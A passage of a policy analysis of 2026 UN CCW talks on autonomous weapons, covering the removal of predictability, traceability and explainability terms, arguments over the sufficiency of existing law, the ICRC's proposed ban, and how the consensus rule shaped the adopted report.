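The June draft also required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the workings of an autonomous weapon to a sufficient degree. None of these terms is in the adopted report. They cover most of Roff and Moyes's first element of control, which is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Traceability also matters to anyone investigating a strike.

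Hankyoreh 21 reports that on 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Italy defended them as safeguards that help people find biases and prevent unintended attacks. Mexico also welcomed them, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham pointed out that engineers in AI and robotics already use these terms, and offered definitions:

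- Predictability means reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- Traceability means recording, preserving and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions.

Turkey argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

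The complaint about unclear terms is fairly weak, because the law of war already relies on imprecise terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", and definitions were available here. Turkey's objection is stronger, but the June draft called only for a sufficient degree. Defenders of the deletion could more plausibly argue that these are engineering standards, which change too quickly for a diplomatic text and suit some weapons better than others. For example, there is little to explain about how a sea mine works.

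In the revised draft of 3 September, the chair tried to keep the terms by clarifying what they meant in this context. The final report requires only that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances. This is weaker, because someone may understand a weapon's effects without being able to explain its behaviour. Our commander may know that the munition sometimes attacks lorries carrying pipes, even if nobody knows why. The final wording also doesn't obviously require a flight recorder. Moon A-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the session, told Hankyoreh 21 that deleting the terms leaves less of a basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

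### Does existing law suffice?

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it sees no convincing case for extra restrictions. It considers human control important for compliance, but wants each state to choose the form and methods of that control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes. Israel regards human judgement and control as possible means of obeying the law, not as separate legal rules. Turkey, which joined the consensus in September, said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

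Three arguments support this position. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions apply whatever weapon an army uses. If an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a rule that keeps people closely involved could lead to more civilian deaths. A treaty specific to autonomous weapons might lead some states to think that anything it doesn't mention is lawful.

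But states that accept the existing law disagree about what it requires of these weapons. They differ on when an attack begins, how many strikes it may include and whether someone must check the target again before impact. Austria told the preparatory meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. Russia's proposal to leave the methods to each state would make this problem worse, since any government could declare its own practice sufficient. Existing law may contain all the necessary duties, but it does not settle how they apply to a weapon that searches for hours after its user has lost contact.

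The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. In August 2026 it proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that would be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

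This ban would not cover our munition, whose target profile represents vehicles, even though its strikes kill the people inside. It probably would cover the drones that reportedly attacked soldiers near Bakhmut. The ban's main advantage is that nobody has to measure how meaningful, appropriate or sufficient a person's control was. However, it would also prohibit any future weapon that could recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier can.

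In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

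### The mandate of November 2026

In its report, the group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, which is a treaty attached to the convention and binding on the states that accept it. It warned that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

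In November the conference gave states two more years to write an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be a binding protocol or a political declaration that no court would enforce. The states seeking a treaty gained a commitment to produce a text, but those opposed to one conceded fairly little, because they can still insist that the text be voluntary.

Drafting will be harder until states decide what kind of document they are writing. The chair has already dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because "shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" sounded like permission to ignore the law. The same problem will come up with almost every new obligation.

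### What consensus does to the principle

The CCW has 128 parties and adopts texts by consensus, so any one party can block a text. About 70 states support negotiations. If all of them were parties, they would make up about 55% of the membership, a majority but short of the 86 votes needed for two-thirds.

The wording that consensus preserved in September was mostly vague or already law. Nearly every state, including Russia, agrees that people should have some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about how much. A general phrase can survive because each state can interpret it in its own way. Israel can accept "control and human judgment" as requiring no continuing control, and Norway can accept it as preserving the human role. A limit on the number of engagements is harder to read in two ways, and it was deleted. The clause on legal reviews was specific and survived, but it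 restates a duty that many states already have.

The consensus rule also rewards late objections. The December draft included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could leave a clause unchallenged for years and reject it in the final week, when the others had most to lose. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". A charitable explanation is that these delegations examined the text closely only when they were about to be associated with it.

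The rule has advantages too. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the September report, and each will find it harder to deny later that control and human judgement are necessary. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, called the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough" despite criticising its definition. If most states wrote a text without these five governments, it would probably be stronger, but the five could ignore it.

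When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, groups of governments negotiated separate treaties, which opened for signature in 1997 and 2008. Both contain clear prohibitions, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the CCW talks fail in the next two years, but several of the states closest to using such weapons would probably not join.
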